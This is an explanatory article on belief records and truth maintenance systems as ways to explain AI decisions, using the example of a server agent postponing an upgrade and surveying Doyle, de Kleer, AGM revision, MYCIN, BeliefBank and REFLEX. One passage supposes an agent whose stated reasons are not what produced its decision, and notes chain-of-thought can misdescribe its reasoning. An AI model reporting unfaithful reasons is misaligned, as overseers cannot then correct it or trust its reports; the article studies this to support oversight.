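# Recording an AI system's beliefs and assumptions to explain its decisions

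## What a belief record is and what it is meant to explain

A belief record is an explicit, updatable and readable list of what an AI system takes to be true. Some designers supply the list from outside the system, and others make the system write its own. The main purpose is to let an overseer, the person responsible for checking, approving or correcting what the system does, look up why it made a decision. The record explains the decision only if the beliefs on the list are the ones that produced it, and most of the difficulty is in meeting this condition.

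A small example shows what a record might contain. An AI agent looks after a company's servers, and one Friday it postpones a software upgrade. It has seen the upgrade fail on a test server, a machine the company keeps for trials, and it assumes that this machine matches the live one. It also assumes that the one engineer who could undo a failure is away until Monday. Its record looks like this:

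| Label | Statement | Kind | Rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | The test server matches the live server | assumption | nothing |
| O1 | The upgrade failed on the test server | observation | nothing |
| B1 | The upgrade will fail on the live server | belief | A1 and O1 together |
| A2 | The one engineer who could undo a failure is away until Monday | assumption | nothing |
| B2 | Nobody could undo a failure before Monday | belief | A2 |
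| D | Postpone the upgrade | decision | B1 alone, or B2 alone |

The table shows an overseer what the agent believed and what it only assumed. A1 and A2 are assumptions because nobody compared the two servers or rang the engineer. Finding out which entries mattered, and what would have changed the decision, takes more work. Suppose the overseer learns that the test server runs an older database, and strikes out A1. B1 then loses its support, but the decision stands because B2 still supports it. If instead the engineer comes home early, B2 no longer holds, but B1 still supports the decision. The decision survives the removal of any single entry above D, so an overseer who checks the entries one at a time may conclude that none of them mattered. The overseer has to check combinations of entries, because D loses its support when A2 is removed together with either A1 or O1.

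Withdrawing a statement means removing it from the record without asserting its opposite. Once A1 is withdrawn, the agent loses its reason to expect a failure on the live server but gains no reason to expect success. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) bases its account of belief revision on this distinction and on the point that a conclusion may still stand after one of the reasons for it is removed.

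### Beliefs, assumptions and reasons

Philosophers use "believe" to mean taking something to be the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that belief in this sense implies neither uncertainty nor active reflection; most people believe that they have heads and seldom think about it. Beliefs explain actions when combined with desires. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Sydney walks to the fridge because she thinks there is beer in it and wants one. Her belief would not explain the walk if she didn't want a beer. Similarly, B1 gives the server agent a reason to postpone only if the agent aims to keep the live server running, and the table doesn't mention that aim. An overseer who is mistaken about the agent's goal could therefore misunderstand the decision even with an accurate list of the agent's beliefs.

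An assumption is a statement that a system relies on without having established it, and which it may have to give up. The agent acts on A1, so A1 is more than a supposition, which one entertains to see what would follow. Philosophers say that someone accepts a statement when they treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not they believe it. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) distinguishes acceptance from belief on the grounds that beliefs respond to evidence and stay stable across contexts, while acceptance changes with the practical stakes. With the same evidence about the servers, the agent might accept A1 when the worst outcome is a weekend's delay but refuse to rely on it when the company's payroll is at risk.

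A justification is a stored link from a belief to the other beliefs or assumptions it rests on, like those in the last column of the table. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that keeps such links for long conversations, and points out that answering a question like "what assumptions does our current decision rest on?" requires a history of dependencies and revisions. However, "rests on" is ambiguous. It can mean that B1 would be a good reason for D, which is a logical relation, or that B1 actually led the agent to D, which is a causal one. A record can have every logical link right and still list a reason that had no influence on the decision.

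Beliefs also come in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. If the agent's credence in A1 is 0.7, and it is certain that the upgrade will fail live if the servers match, then its credence in B1 ought to be at least 0.7. A table that lists B1 as a belief without a credence hides any remaining doubt, which might matter a good deal to an overseer.

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report for the US standards agency NIST, defines an explanation as the evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process. The definition is deliberately broad, and even a false account satisfies it. Overseers of the server agent need a stricter kind of explanation, one that gives the beliefs, assumptions and goals that led it to postpone. Without such an account, they could still learn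 what would have changed the decision by running the agent again with different inputs. The report discusses answers of this sort as counterfactual explanations (if you had arrived fifteen minutes earlier, you would have caught the train) and notes that they need not reveal a system's inner workings.

### The systems that would have the beliefs

Most current work on belief records concerns language models. A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula, that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. To write a sentence, the model picks a likely piece, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Training sets the constants in the formula, called weights. Activations are the numbers the network computes internally while it processes a particular input. If a model has beliefs, Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial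 Intelligence*, would look for the ones in use at a given moment in its activations and the dormant ones in its weights. Neither the weights nor the activations contain a sentence such as "the test server matches the live server", so an engineer could print every number in the network and still learn nothing about A1.

Many models also write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. The model takes its own earlier words as input when it computes the next ones, so the chain can influence the answer. Because the chain is in ordinary language, it looks like a ready-made belief record, but Chalmers warns that it can misdescribe the process inside the network or leave things out. For example, the server agent could write a paragraph about the failed test and never mention the absent engineer.

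An agent, in the textbook sense, is anything we can view as perceiving its surroundings and acting on them. A language model becomes an agent in this sense when a program repeatedly passes it observations, such as a test result or an email, and carries out the actions it chooses. The program may also keep notes. *AI Wellbeing (2025)* describes language agents with files that hold their beliefs, desires, plans and observations in plain language, which is a rudimentary belief record.

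Whether "belief" is the right word here is debatable. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, cautions against using it freely for a simple chat program, which cannot check whether a pot is full of water, but thinks less caution is needed as designers add capabilities. The server agent can at least run a test and read the result. Chalmers proposes avoiding the question by using a broader notion. For example, a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has a target of 70, and these states can explain its behaviour without implying that it has a mind. Most practical work on belief records needs only this broader notion.

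### Three ways a record can fail

A record may be wrong about the world. If the test server has an older database than the live one, A1 is false, and B1 may be false too. This is the least worrying failure for an overseer, because an accurate record of a false belief is what they need to find and correct the mistake.

A record may also fail to report what produced the decision. Suppose training has left the agent with a tendency to postpone any change requested on a Friday, and A1, O1 and A2, though all true, played no part in the decision. The overseer replaces the test server and calls the engineer back, but neither step affects this tendency. The next Friday, the agent postpones again and gives a new list of equally sensible reasons.

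Finally, the reader may misunderstand a record that is both true and accurate about the decision. An overseer who thinks D needs both B1 and B2 will bring the engineer back and expect the upgrade to go ahead. Another may think the agent had checked A1. Phillips and colleagues similarly distinguish between whether a decision is correct, whether its explanation is accurate, and whether the intended audience can understand the explanation.

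The usual term for a record or explanation that reports what actually produced the decision is faithful. One that merely convinces people is plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing the two is dangerous, and give the case of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is persuasive and does not reflect how the program reached its prediction, the judge may be worse off than with none. (Some writers use "faithful" for a different property, whether a model's output sticks to what the user gave it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models (2025)* warns against mixing up the two. The server agent could quote the test log to the letter and still misreport why it postponed.)

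People also cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that if people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. Better performance with explanations does not show that they are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words, and their results would improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

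The remaining option is to change the situation and observe what the agent does. Two agents could both keep the table above while one acts only on B1 and the other only on B2. Both postpone the upgrade on Friday, so that decision doesn't show which belief each acts on. If the engineer then returns early, the agent that acts on B2 goes ahead with the upgrade and the other still waits. Many published tests of faithfulness depend on a similar idea, which Jacovi and Goldberg state as the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This is a strong assumption, and other tests start from different ones. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations (2026)* describes all the available measures as proxies whose results can vary with the task and the model, and counts their validation as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg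 expect that no explanation will ever be perfectly faithful, since any explanation simplifies. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and kinds of input, and whether that is enough for its intended use.

### Four positions and the questions that divide them

One approach is to keep the record in a separate program, which stores each belief with its justifications and works out which beliefs lose their support when an assumption is withdrawn. Doyle (1977) named such programs in *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving*.

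Another approach allows an agent to act only on beliefs it has written down. In *ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025), the model first rewrites its belief state, a summary of everything it has learned so far that matters for its next action. It then chooses the action from the task instructions and that summary, without the earlier history. The aim was mainly to save memory, but the summary could also show an overseer which beliefs an action was based on. This needs to be tested, because Jacovi and Goldberg warn against accepting that a design is inherently interpretable until someone has verified it.

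A third group would leave the agent unchanged and read its beliefs from inside the network, using tools such as probes. Probes are small classifiers trained to detect a particular piece of information in the network's activations. Chalmers's long-term goal is a thought log, a running list of a system's beliefs, goals and credences drawn from its internal workings.

Sceptics doubt that there are definite beliefs to record. According to *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents? (2026)*, several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may fit a system equally well, in which case a thought log would reflect the interpreter's choices. In the example of the postponed upgrade, the agent might be waiting because it thinks failure is likely and minds it moderately, or because it thinks failure is unlikely but minds it very much.

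These positions part on four questions:

1. When someone withdraws an assumption, does the system give up the conclusions that depended on it and keep those that still have support?
2. Do the beliefs a system states match its internal states and its choices?
3. Does changing a recorded belief change what the system does?
4. Do belief records help the people who oversee AI systems?

A separate program can do well on the first question by design, provided somebody has entered the right links, whereas a language model working from the text of a conversation has to work out again which beliefs still hold. The second question is the natural test for anyone who wants to read beliefs from inside the system, though a sceptic will ask what a stated belief is supposed to match. The bottleneck design has the most to gain on the third question, since the agent has no other notes to act on. A program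 that merely keeps a record alongside the agent doesn't ensure that the agent acts on that record. The last question applies to every design, and even a sceptic who denies that a record lists what the system believes could welcome one that helped overseers catch more mistakes.

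## Storing every belief with its reasons in a separate program

An agent that computes its decisions from a belief record can explain them exactly. In the example of the postponed upgrade, the agent would postpone because its program had marked D as supported, based on the entries D rests on. An overseer who followed the links back from D would retrace the computation that led to the decision, rather than reconstruct the agent's reasons afterwards. This is the best argument for keeping the record in a separate program, known as a truth maintenance system. Doyle noted in 1977 that other programs could easily query such a system for the basic material of explanations.

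A problem solver contains the knowledge about servers and engineers and draws the inferences. It reports each inference to a separate program, the truth maintenance system, which stores it as a justification and works out which statements currently have support. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) emphasises that the system treats statements as symbols with no internal structure. "The upgrade will fail" might as well be "X17", and the system can even mark a statement and its negation as believed at the same time. *A Beginner's Guide to Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems* (Mason, 1992) makes the problem solver responsible for detecting the contradiction and reporting it.

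### From reasons to beliefs

*Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) gives a simplified formal account of the system Doyle had built by 1979. Every statement has a node, which is "in" if the program currently believes the statement and "out" if it doesn't. The nodes for "the upgrade will fail" and "the upgrade will succeed" can both be out, which is how the system represents a withdrawn belief.

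A justification is a triple (I, O, c), where the inlist I contains nodes that must be in, the outlist O contains nodes that must be out, and c is the node that follows. If N is the set of all nodes that are in, then c must belong to N whenever I ⊆ N and O ∩ N = ∅. A justification with two empty lists makes its node a premise, which holds unconditionally. A justification with a nonempty outlist makes its node an assumption, because the node stays in only as long as the listed statements lack support.

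A1 and A2 therefore each need something on their outlists. The table adds C1, "someone has given a reason to doubt A1", and C2, the same statement about A2.

| Node | Must be in | Must be out | Friday | After C1 comes in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1: reason to doubt A1 | no justification yet | no justification yet | out | in |
| A1: the servers match | nothing | C1 | in | out |
| O1: the upgrade failed on the test server | nothing | nothing | in | in |
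| B1: it will fail on the live server | A1 and O1 | nothing | in | out |
| C2: reason to doubt A2 | no justification yet | no justification yet | out | out |
| A2: the engineer is away | nothing | C2 | in | in |
| B2: nobody could undo a failure | A2 | nothing | in | in |
| D: postpone | B1, or else B2 | nothing | in | in |

Suppose the overseer discovers the older database and enters C1 as a premise. The program looks for nodes that have C1 on a list and finds A1. The only justification for A1 requires C1 to be out, so the program marks A1 out, then follows the link from A1 to B1 and marks B1 out too. D loses its justification from B1 but stays in because the one from B2 still holds. Researchers have tested whether language models give up the right conclusions without such links.

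Checking the justifications one at a time isn't enough, because two nodes can justify each other. Suppose the problem solver also enters R, "the upgrade is risky", on the grounds that the company postponed it, and then adds R as a further reason to postpone. If A1 and A2 both go out, D still has a valid justification from R, and R has one from D, so both would stay in indefinitely. Doyle prevents this by requiring well-founded support, which means that every node that is in must have a finite, noncircular argument from the valid justifications. D and R have no such argument, so both go out. He calls a set of nodes a legal state if it satisfies every justification and all its members have well-founded support.

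Some sets of reasons allow more than one legal state. A company with two engineers might assume that Ana is on call unless Ben is, and that Ben is on call unless Ana is. Either belief can be in while the other is out, and the reasons don't determine which. Doyle designed his program to pick the state closest to the previous one, though it only approximated this because the exact choice took too long to compute. Two programs with identical reasons can therefore end up with different beliefs if the reasons arrived in a different order. Other sets of reasons allow no legal state. If three nodes form a circle in which each is in only when the next is out, the relabelling never ends, as Mason warns.

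The system also has a procedure for contradictions. Suppose a colleague who hasn't heard about the postponement runs the upgrade on the live server on Saturday, and it succeeds. The problem solver enters the success as a premise, O2, and reports that O2 and B1 contradict each other. Older programs would have undone their assumptions one at a time, starting with the most recent, until the contradiction disappeared. Shapiro (1998), in *Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems*, imagines a program with a hundred assertions that hits a contradiction when it adds the next one and has to work back from the hundredth. With this method, if the server agent had adopted A2 last, it would needlessly give up its belief about the absent engineer.

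Dependency-directed backtracking instead follows the stored links back from the contradiction. B1 rests on O1 and A1. The procedure never removes premises, so it keeps O1 and O2 and selects A1 as the assumption to reject. The program then gives C1 a justification that rests on O1 and O2, which puts A1 out. An overseer who asks why A1 went out will find the two conflicting test results.

If the chain included a second assumption, for instance that both runs used the same version of the software, the program would have to choose which assumption to reject. Doyle limits the candidates to assumptions that don't depend on other assumptions, but Mason says the choice among them is arbitrary. SNeBR, a system Shapiro developed with João Martins, shows the user all the candidates and lets them decide. That seems better for an overseer, who might otherwise mistake an arbitrary choice for a finding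 about the servers.

### Listing the assumptions behind each belief

Doyle's system holds one set of beliefs at a time. An overseer who wants to know what the agent would conclude without A1 has to change labels throughout the network and can't efficiently change them back. De Kleer ran into this problem while writing programs that find faults in electronic circuits. Such a program assumes that every component works, predicts the measurements and compares them with the real ones. When they differ, at least one assumption is wrong, and the program needs to explore several incompatible possibilities side by side. De Kleer solved this by attaching to each belief the sets of assumptions under which it holds.

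An environment is a set of assumptions, and a node holds in an environment if it follows from those assumptions and the stored justifications. Each node has a label that lists environments. The label must be sound, meaning that the node holds in every listed environment, and complete, meaning that every consistent environment in which the node holds contains a listed one. It must also be minimal, meaning that no listed environment contains another, and consistent, meaning that no listed environment leads to a contradiction.

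In the upgrade example, A1 has the label {{A1}} because it holds if assumed. O1 is a premise and needs no assumptions, so its label is {{}}, which contains only the empty environment. To label a node that has one justification, the program takes one environment from the label of each node the justification rests on, forms their union, and repeats this for every combination. B1 has only one combination, {A1} ∪ {} = {A1}, so its label is {{A1}}. B2 similarly gets {{A2}}. D has two justifications, so the program pools the results from both to get the label {{A1}, {A2}}. The larger set {A1, A2} would also support D, but a minimal label leaves it out.

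Withdrawing A1 now requires no relabelling. The overseer asks whether D holds in the environment {A2}, and the program finds that it does because {A2} contains an environment in D's label. The empty environment contains none, so the overseer can tell from the label that D no longer holds if both assumptions are withdrawn.

The label doesn't mention O1, though, because labels list only assumptions and O1 is a premise. If an overseer might want to question the test result, the designer has to enter O1 as an assumption in advance, and D's label then becomes {{A1, O1}, {A2}}.

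This program also handles contradictions differently. With O1 still a premise, Saturday's success, O2, holds in the empty environment, and B1 holds in {A1}. O2 contradicts B1, so the program records {A1} as a nogood, de Kleer's term for a set of assumptions that cannot all be true. It then deletes {A1}, and any environment containing it, from every label. B1's label becomes empty and D's shrinks to {{A2}}, so the decision still holds but now depends only on A2.

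One of de Kleer's examples shows the full procedure. Two beliefs with the labels {{A, B}, {B, C, D}} and {{A, C}, {D, E}} together imply a third, and {A, B, E} is a nogood. Joining one set from each label gives {A, B, C}, {A, B, D, E}, {A, B, C, D} and {B, C, D, E}. The program drops {A, B, C, D} because it contains {A, B, C}, and drops {A, B, D, E} because it contains the nogood. The third belief gets the label {{A, B, C}, {B, C, D, E}}.

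### What supports a decision and what caused it

De Kleer points out that the labels don't depend on the order in which assumptions and justifications arrive. They are therefore a good guide to what supports D now, but not to what led to it. Suppose the agent derived B1 at noon on Friday and immediately postponed the upgrade. At two o'clock it opened the engineer's calendar and added A2 and B2. D's label is now {{A1}, {A2}}, the same as if both reasons had been there at noon. An overseer who looks at three o'clock will see two reasons, but only B1 can have influenced the decision.

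A label may even omit the actual cause of a decision. If the agent had first derived D from A1 and another assumption, A3, and later found an argument that needs only A1, the program would drop {A1, A3} from the label as redundant, even though A3 contributed to the decision. The old argument would remain in the justifications, which de Kleer's nodes store along with their labels. Shapiro's description of assumption-based systems as keeping no record of intermediate steps is therefore true only of the labels. But the justifications have no dates, so an overseer can't tell from them which argument the agent had at noon.

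Doyle's program comes closer to recording the cause, because it picks one valid justification for each node as its current support. On Friday, the support for D might be the justification from B1. Once A1 goes out, the program switches D's support to the justification from B2, so an overseer who asks on Monday about Friday's decision will be shown B2 instead of B1. Keeping a dated log of these changes would solve the problem.

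A log wouldn't help if the problem solver reported the wrong reasons. For instance, its code might contain a rule to postpone Friday requests while it reports B1 as the justification. The truth maintenance system would store that link and correctly derive its consequences. Shapiro notes that no logical principle ties an assertion to its justifications in such a system. SNeBR reduces this risk by working out the assumptions behind a conclusion from the rule of inference that produced it. De Kleer was concerned that problem solvers decided what to do next without informing the truth maintenance system, and proposed that they communicate all such decisions to it.

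The claim to exactness therefore holds only if the problem solver accurately reports its inferences and acts only on nodes labeled "in". A conventional program has an advantage over a neural network here because its designers can check both conditions by reading its code, where they would find the rule about Fridays.

### Revising beliefs without storing reasons

*On the logic of theory change* (Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, 1985) introduced the AGM theory, an account of belief change that doesn't need reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes a belief state in this theory as a set K of sentences that includes all its logical consequences. Expansion, written K + p, adds a sentence p and whatever then follows. Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p. Revision, K ∗ p, adds p while keeping the set consistent. It can be defined as K ∗ p = (K ÷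 ¬p) + p, which removes the negation of p and then adds p.

Contraction corresponds to withdrawal, and there are usually several ways to do it. Someone who stops believing "p and q" could give up p or q, and logic alone doesn't determine which. The AGM postulates narrow the options. For example, the contracted set may contain nothing new, and it must no longer imply the withdrawn belief unless that belief is a logical truth. Gärdenfors added an ordering called epistemic entrenchment, which ranks beliefs by how useful they are. The less entrenched beliefs go first, so a person would normally give up a single observation before a law of nature.

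Gärdenfors thought that this ordering could serve most of the purposes of stored reasons. Doyle retells his example of someone who believes that it is raining, that Oscar wears his hat if it rains, and that Oscar is wearing his hat. Suppose this person gives up the belief about the rain. They also give up the belief about the hat if "Oscar wears his hat only when it rains" is more entrenched than "if it isn't raining, Oscar wears his hat", and keep it if the ranking is reversed. Similarly, the server agent would keep D after giving up A1 if "either the servers match or we should postpone" is more entrenched than A1 itself. The ordering can give the right result, but an overseer would find it hard to learn about the absent engineer from it.

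Gärdenfors also objected to storing reasons at all, because people seldom remember why they believe things and often go on believing them after the original evidence has been discredited. He thought that keeping track of sources takes far more effort than it is worth, since people rarely withdraw a justification. Doyle replies that a useful computer system needn't work like a human mind, and that Gärdenfors never compared the effort the two approaches require. If no justification has an outlist, the time needed to update the beliefs grows at worst with the cube of the number of beliefs involved. With outlists, the time can grow exponentially, but so can the time needed for revision with a fixed entrenchment ordering, and the ordering itself would presumably have to change as the agent learns. Doyle admits that he has no precise figure for how much computation that change would take. Even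 if Gärdenfors is right that reasons rarely fail, overseers want the record for the cases when they do.

Recovery, the most disputed AGM postulate, shows what is lost when beliefs are stored without their reasons. It requires that someone who gives up a belief and then accepts it again regains all their original beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a reader who learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. On hearing that the book is a novel, the reader stops believing that she had any children. A reliable source then says that she did have a child. According to recovery, the reader should again believe in both the son and the daughter, though nothing supports either belief any longer. In a truth maintenance system, both beliefs would rest on the assumption that the book is factual. They would not return, because the new source gives no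 reason to think the book is factual.

Pollock and Gillies, in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, conclude that no theory can work if it is based only on the set of beliefs and their logical relations, because the right change depends on the arguments behind the beliefs. But *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* shows that the reason-based approach and the AGM-style approach are mathematically equivalent. The equivalence matters less to an overseer than to a logician, because two records can produce the same changes of belief even if only one of them is readable as a list of reasons. The AGM theory is still useful for choosing which belief to give up when beliefs conflict, since it recommends giving up whatever is least entrenched and losing as little as possible. In 1998 Shapiro knew of no working truth maintenance system that chose the belief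 whose removal would eliminate the fewest others, and found that the two research communities hardly cited each other.

### What a list of rules leaves out

Doctors could question a program about its reasoning before these systems existed. In the 1970s, Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford University built MYCIN, which used several hundred if-then rules to advise on treating bacterial infections. It started from a question, such as which organism was responsible, looked for rules that could answer it, and asked the doctor for the facts those rules needed. If the doctor responded to a question by typing WHY, MYCIN showed the rule it was trying to apply. Typing WHY again showed the rule that needed the first rule's result. Typing HOW showed the rules that had led to a conclusion. These answers were accurate in the sense that MYCIN actually ran the rules it displayed.

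William Clancey tried to use the same rules to teach medical students and found that they weren't enough, as he explained in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983). One of his examples is a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug stains growing teeth, but the rule doesn't include this reason, so WHY could not display it. A doctor needs to know the reason to judge when to break the rule, since saving a child's life might justify staining their teeth.

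Clancey also found that rule authors had left decisions implicit in the order of a rule's conditions. A rule about meningitis checked that the patient was an adult before it checked for alcoholism. This order kept MYCIN from asking whether a small child was an alcoholic, but the rule didn't record that reason, so the trace showed every step without explaining why age came first.

William Swartout designed XPLAIN, also published in 1983, to supply the missing reasons. He used it to build a program that advised doctors on doses of the heart drug digitalis. He gave XPLAIN medical facts and general principles of treatment, and it generated the program from these, so he didn't write the rules directly. XPLAIN also recorded how it derived each step. When the finished program asked about a patient's calcium level, XPLAIN could therefore explain that high calcium can contribute to a dangerous heart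 rhythm. The explanations go back only as far as the medical facts, for which the program holds no further justification.

The server agent's record has the same kind of gap: it links D to B2 but omits why having nobody to undo a failure is a reason to postpone. Perhaps the reason is that the company's customers rely on the server at weekends. If they stopped, the link would no longer make sense, but every label would stay the same. To avoid this, the designer could add the customers' reliance as another assumption on which the link depends. De Kleer recommends this technique for any justification that somebody may later want to retract.

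### Degrees of belief, growing labels and beliefs written by hand

A node that is either in or out can't show how strongly a statement is supported. Brian Falkenhainer's *Towards a General-Purpose Belief Maintenance System* (1986) describes a program that instead gives each statement two numbers, one for the support in its favour and one for the support against it. The amount by which their sum falls short of 1 represents ignorance. When one number changes, the program updates all the statements that depend on it. If every number is 0 or 1, the program behaves like an ordinary truth maintenance system.

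For example, suppose the evidence supports A1 to degree 0.7 and A2 to degree 0.6, there is no evidence against either, and all the links are certain. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, D has support 1 − (0.3 × 0.4) = 0.88. When the overseer withdraws A1, D's support drops to 0.6. The ordinary label is "in" both times, so it doesn't show that the case for postponing has weakened. Using degrees of support, however, requires someone to supply the numbers and decide whether the evidence is independent.

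De Kleer's labels have a different drawback, their size. With n assumptions there are 2ⁿ possible environments. If a decision needs twenty beliefs, and each could rest on either of two assumptions, its label has to list every way of choosing one assumption for each belief, which makes 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, environments. The label would be correct, but no overseer could read it. Doyle's system would need only 41 justifications for the same decision, two for each belief and one for the decision itself.

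De Kleer expected such cases to be rare. He considered his system practical even with a thousand assumptions, because contradictions tend to show up in small sets, and each nogood rules out all the larger sets that contain it. Mason's group built a similar system to interpret signals, but it "ran like a snail". Measurements showed that it spent most of its time managing dependencies, and it became fast enough only after the group simplified the structure. Mason advises against the assumption-based design for problems that need only one or a few solutions.

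The most serious limit is that people have to write most of the statements and rules. De Kleer concedes that deciding which assumptions to create can be difficult. He also considers it crucial that two forms of the same statement share a node, which only the problem solver can ensure. If one rule refers to "the engineer is away until Monday" and another to "no database staff this weekend", the truth maintenance system treats them as unrelated. If the overseer withdrew the first when the engineer came home, the second would still support the decision to postpone.

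## Attaching such a program to a language model

Language models can do much of the work that people once did by hand for a truth maintenance system. A model can supply statements, suggest which ones follow from which, and often recognize when two differently worded sentences mean the same thing. But its answers contradict each other, and the first designs used the separate program mainly to repair those contradictions.

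### Flipping answers that clash

*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) put thousands of yes/no questions about animals and plants to a language model and stored its answers in a separate memory. Each stored belief consists of a sentence, a label (true or false) and a weight between 0 and 1 that reflects the model's confidence, such as ("a poodle is a dog", true, 0.9). The paper also supplied 2,612 constraints, for example that anything that is a dog has a tail, each with a penalty for breaking it. A constraint solver then searches for the labels that minimize the sum of the weights of all the answers it flips and the penalties of all the constraints that remain broken.

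In one case the model had answered that a pine is a plant, a tree and a vertebrate, and the solver rejected "vertebrate". Some invented numbers illustrate why. Suppose the answers have weights of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, which are the penalties for rejecting them. Suppose also that there is a penalty of 1 for breaking the constraint that nothing is both a plant and a vertebrate, and the same for breaking the constraint that every tree is a plant. Keeping all three answers breaks the first constraint, for a penalty of 1. Rejecting only "plant" gives 1.9, because it adds 0.9 for the flip and 1 for having a tree that isn't a plant. Rejecting both "plant" and "tree" gives 1.8. Rejecting only "vertebrate" gives the lowest total, 0.6, so the solver does that.

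The solver can also introduce errors. It flipped the model's correct answer that a rat is not a cat, because the model also believed that rats have tails and catch mice, and several such weak hints outweighed one strong constraint.

A second mechanism adds the model's earlier answers to new questions. The model answered yes when asked whether a swallow has gills, but no when the question included its earlier answer that a swallow is not a fish.

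Kassner and colleagues measured consistency by counting how often the system believed a constraint's conclusion when it believed the condition. The solver raised this figure from 72.5% to 96.0%, and adding the reminders raised it to 97.0%. Accuracy, measured by F1, which penalises both false alarms and omissions, rose from 69.3 to 85.8 with the solver and to 86.6 with the reminders added. In a brief test, a person corrected the wrong beliefs in the memory, six on average, after the first tenth of the questions. Final accuracy and consistency each rose by two points beyond the effect of the corrections themselves, so an overseer's correction can spread to other beliefs.

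However, people had to select and check the constraints, and an overseer learns less from a constraint than from a justification. *MemShift* (2026) points out that BeliefBank's constraints relate beliefs to one another but don't link a derived value to its sources. An overseer could find out that "vertebrate" conflicted with "plant", but not why the model had answered "vertebrate".

### Asking the model for its reasons

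Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models with Rationality*, had the model supply the rules as well. For each possible answer to a multiple-choice question, their system, REFLEX, asks the model for statements that would together imply that answer. It then asks whether the model believes each statement and accepts that together they imply the answer. REFLEX repeats this procedure for the supporting statements and for the negation of every statement, producing a graph that averages more than 350 nodes per question. A solver of the same kind as BeliefBank's then flips labels to remove contradictions, and the system reads its answer from the result.

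One question was what heating ice will do. The model rejected the correct answer, that it will leave a puddle. But it believed that heating ice makes it melt and that melting produces a puddle, and it accepted that these two statements imply the answer it had rejected. The smallest change that resolved the contradiction was to mark that answer as true.

REFLEX raised consistency on three sets of questions from 85.7–88.2% to about 96%, but changed accuracy by at most one percentage point. BeliefBank probably gained accuracy because people had checked its constraints, which brought in knowledge from outside the model. REFLEX could only make the model's answers consistent with each other. A missing rule accounted for about 30% of the 50 wrong answers examined. For example, the system concluded that nobody can survive the loss of a lung because it had never generated the rule that one lung is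 enough.

A REFLEX graph faithfully explains the system's answer because the system computes the answer from the graph. Kassner and colleagues claim this only for the system as a whole, not for the reasoning inside the language model. If the server agent worked this way, an overseer would know that it postponed the upgrade because B1 and B2 were in its graph, but not why the model was confident of B1. REFLEX also builds a new graph for every question, so an overseer has no lasting record to update when an assumption fails.

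### Following a conversation

He and his colleagues designed their program to maintain such a record over a long conversation. A language model, called the interpreter, reads each utterance and classifies it as one or more of eight operations. A symbolic engine, an ordinary program much like Doyle's, then updates a map of what supports each claim and whether the claim is still accepted.

| Operation | Example | Main effect on the map |
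|---|---|---|
| Observe | "The upgrade failed on the test server." | Adds an active record with no supports |
| Hypothesize | "It will fail on the live server too." | Adds an active record with its supports |
| Support | "Both servers run the same software." | Adds the evidence to an existing claim's supports |
| Undermine | "The test server's database looks old." | Marks an active claim as weakened |
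| Revise | "The servers don't match after all." | Marks the earlier claim as abandoned |
| Resolve | "Agreed, we postpone." | Marks a claim as resolved |
| Expand awareness | "Could the network be at fault?" | Adds a possibility nobody had considered |
| Question | "When is the engineer back?" | Stores the question and changes no claim |

The engine also tracks who committed to which claim and how plausible the remaining possibilities are, but the check uses only the links and the labels. Claims marked active or resolved are in good standing. To check a statement c, the program follows every link from its record to the supporting records, then to their supports, and so on. Let Dep*(c) be the set of all records it can reach, including c itself, and let S be the set of records in good standing. Then c is grounded if and only if Dep*(c) ⊆ S. The program visits each record and link at most once,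 so its running time grows in proportion to the size of the map, and it makes no further calls to the language model. It flags an ungrounded statement so that the model can try again or a person can review it.

The same links can be followed in reverse, from a withdrawn assumption to everything that rests on it. He and colleagues illustrate this with an invented conversation about adding shared editing to a document editor. Alice, who leads the product, chooses a software library on three assumptions: documents stay short, people edit them in short bursts, and a plan for long-running documents remains unconfirmed. Bob, an engineer, thinks the choice is short-sighted, and the map records his dissent. A week later, the company confirms the plan. The reverse search flags Alice's decision for review, but not the team's conclusions about access control, which rest on other grounds. The team can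 then return to Bob's objection without reopening everything else.

### Structured updates and raw text

He and his colleagues tested the program on three benchmarks. In some runs, they gave the engine each change in structured form, directly from the benchmark, to test it without the interpreter. In others, GPT-4o had to extract every change from raw text. They compared both with a model that only read the text and with a standard retrieval method that picks out the passages most similar to the question.

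ReviseQA tests whether a model can tell if a conclusion still holds after each of seven successive edits to its premises. The score is the share of scenarios in which the model answers correctly after each of the first two edits, or after each of the seven. One MemoryAgentBench test presents up to 18,332 numbered facts, replaces 35–40% of them along the way, and tests the model on the current values. Answering takes either one fact or a chain of several, depending on the question. BEAM consists of long open-ended conversations without structured updates, so it could test only the raw-text version.

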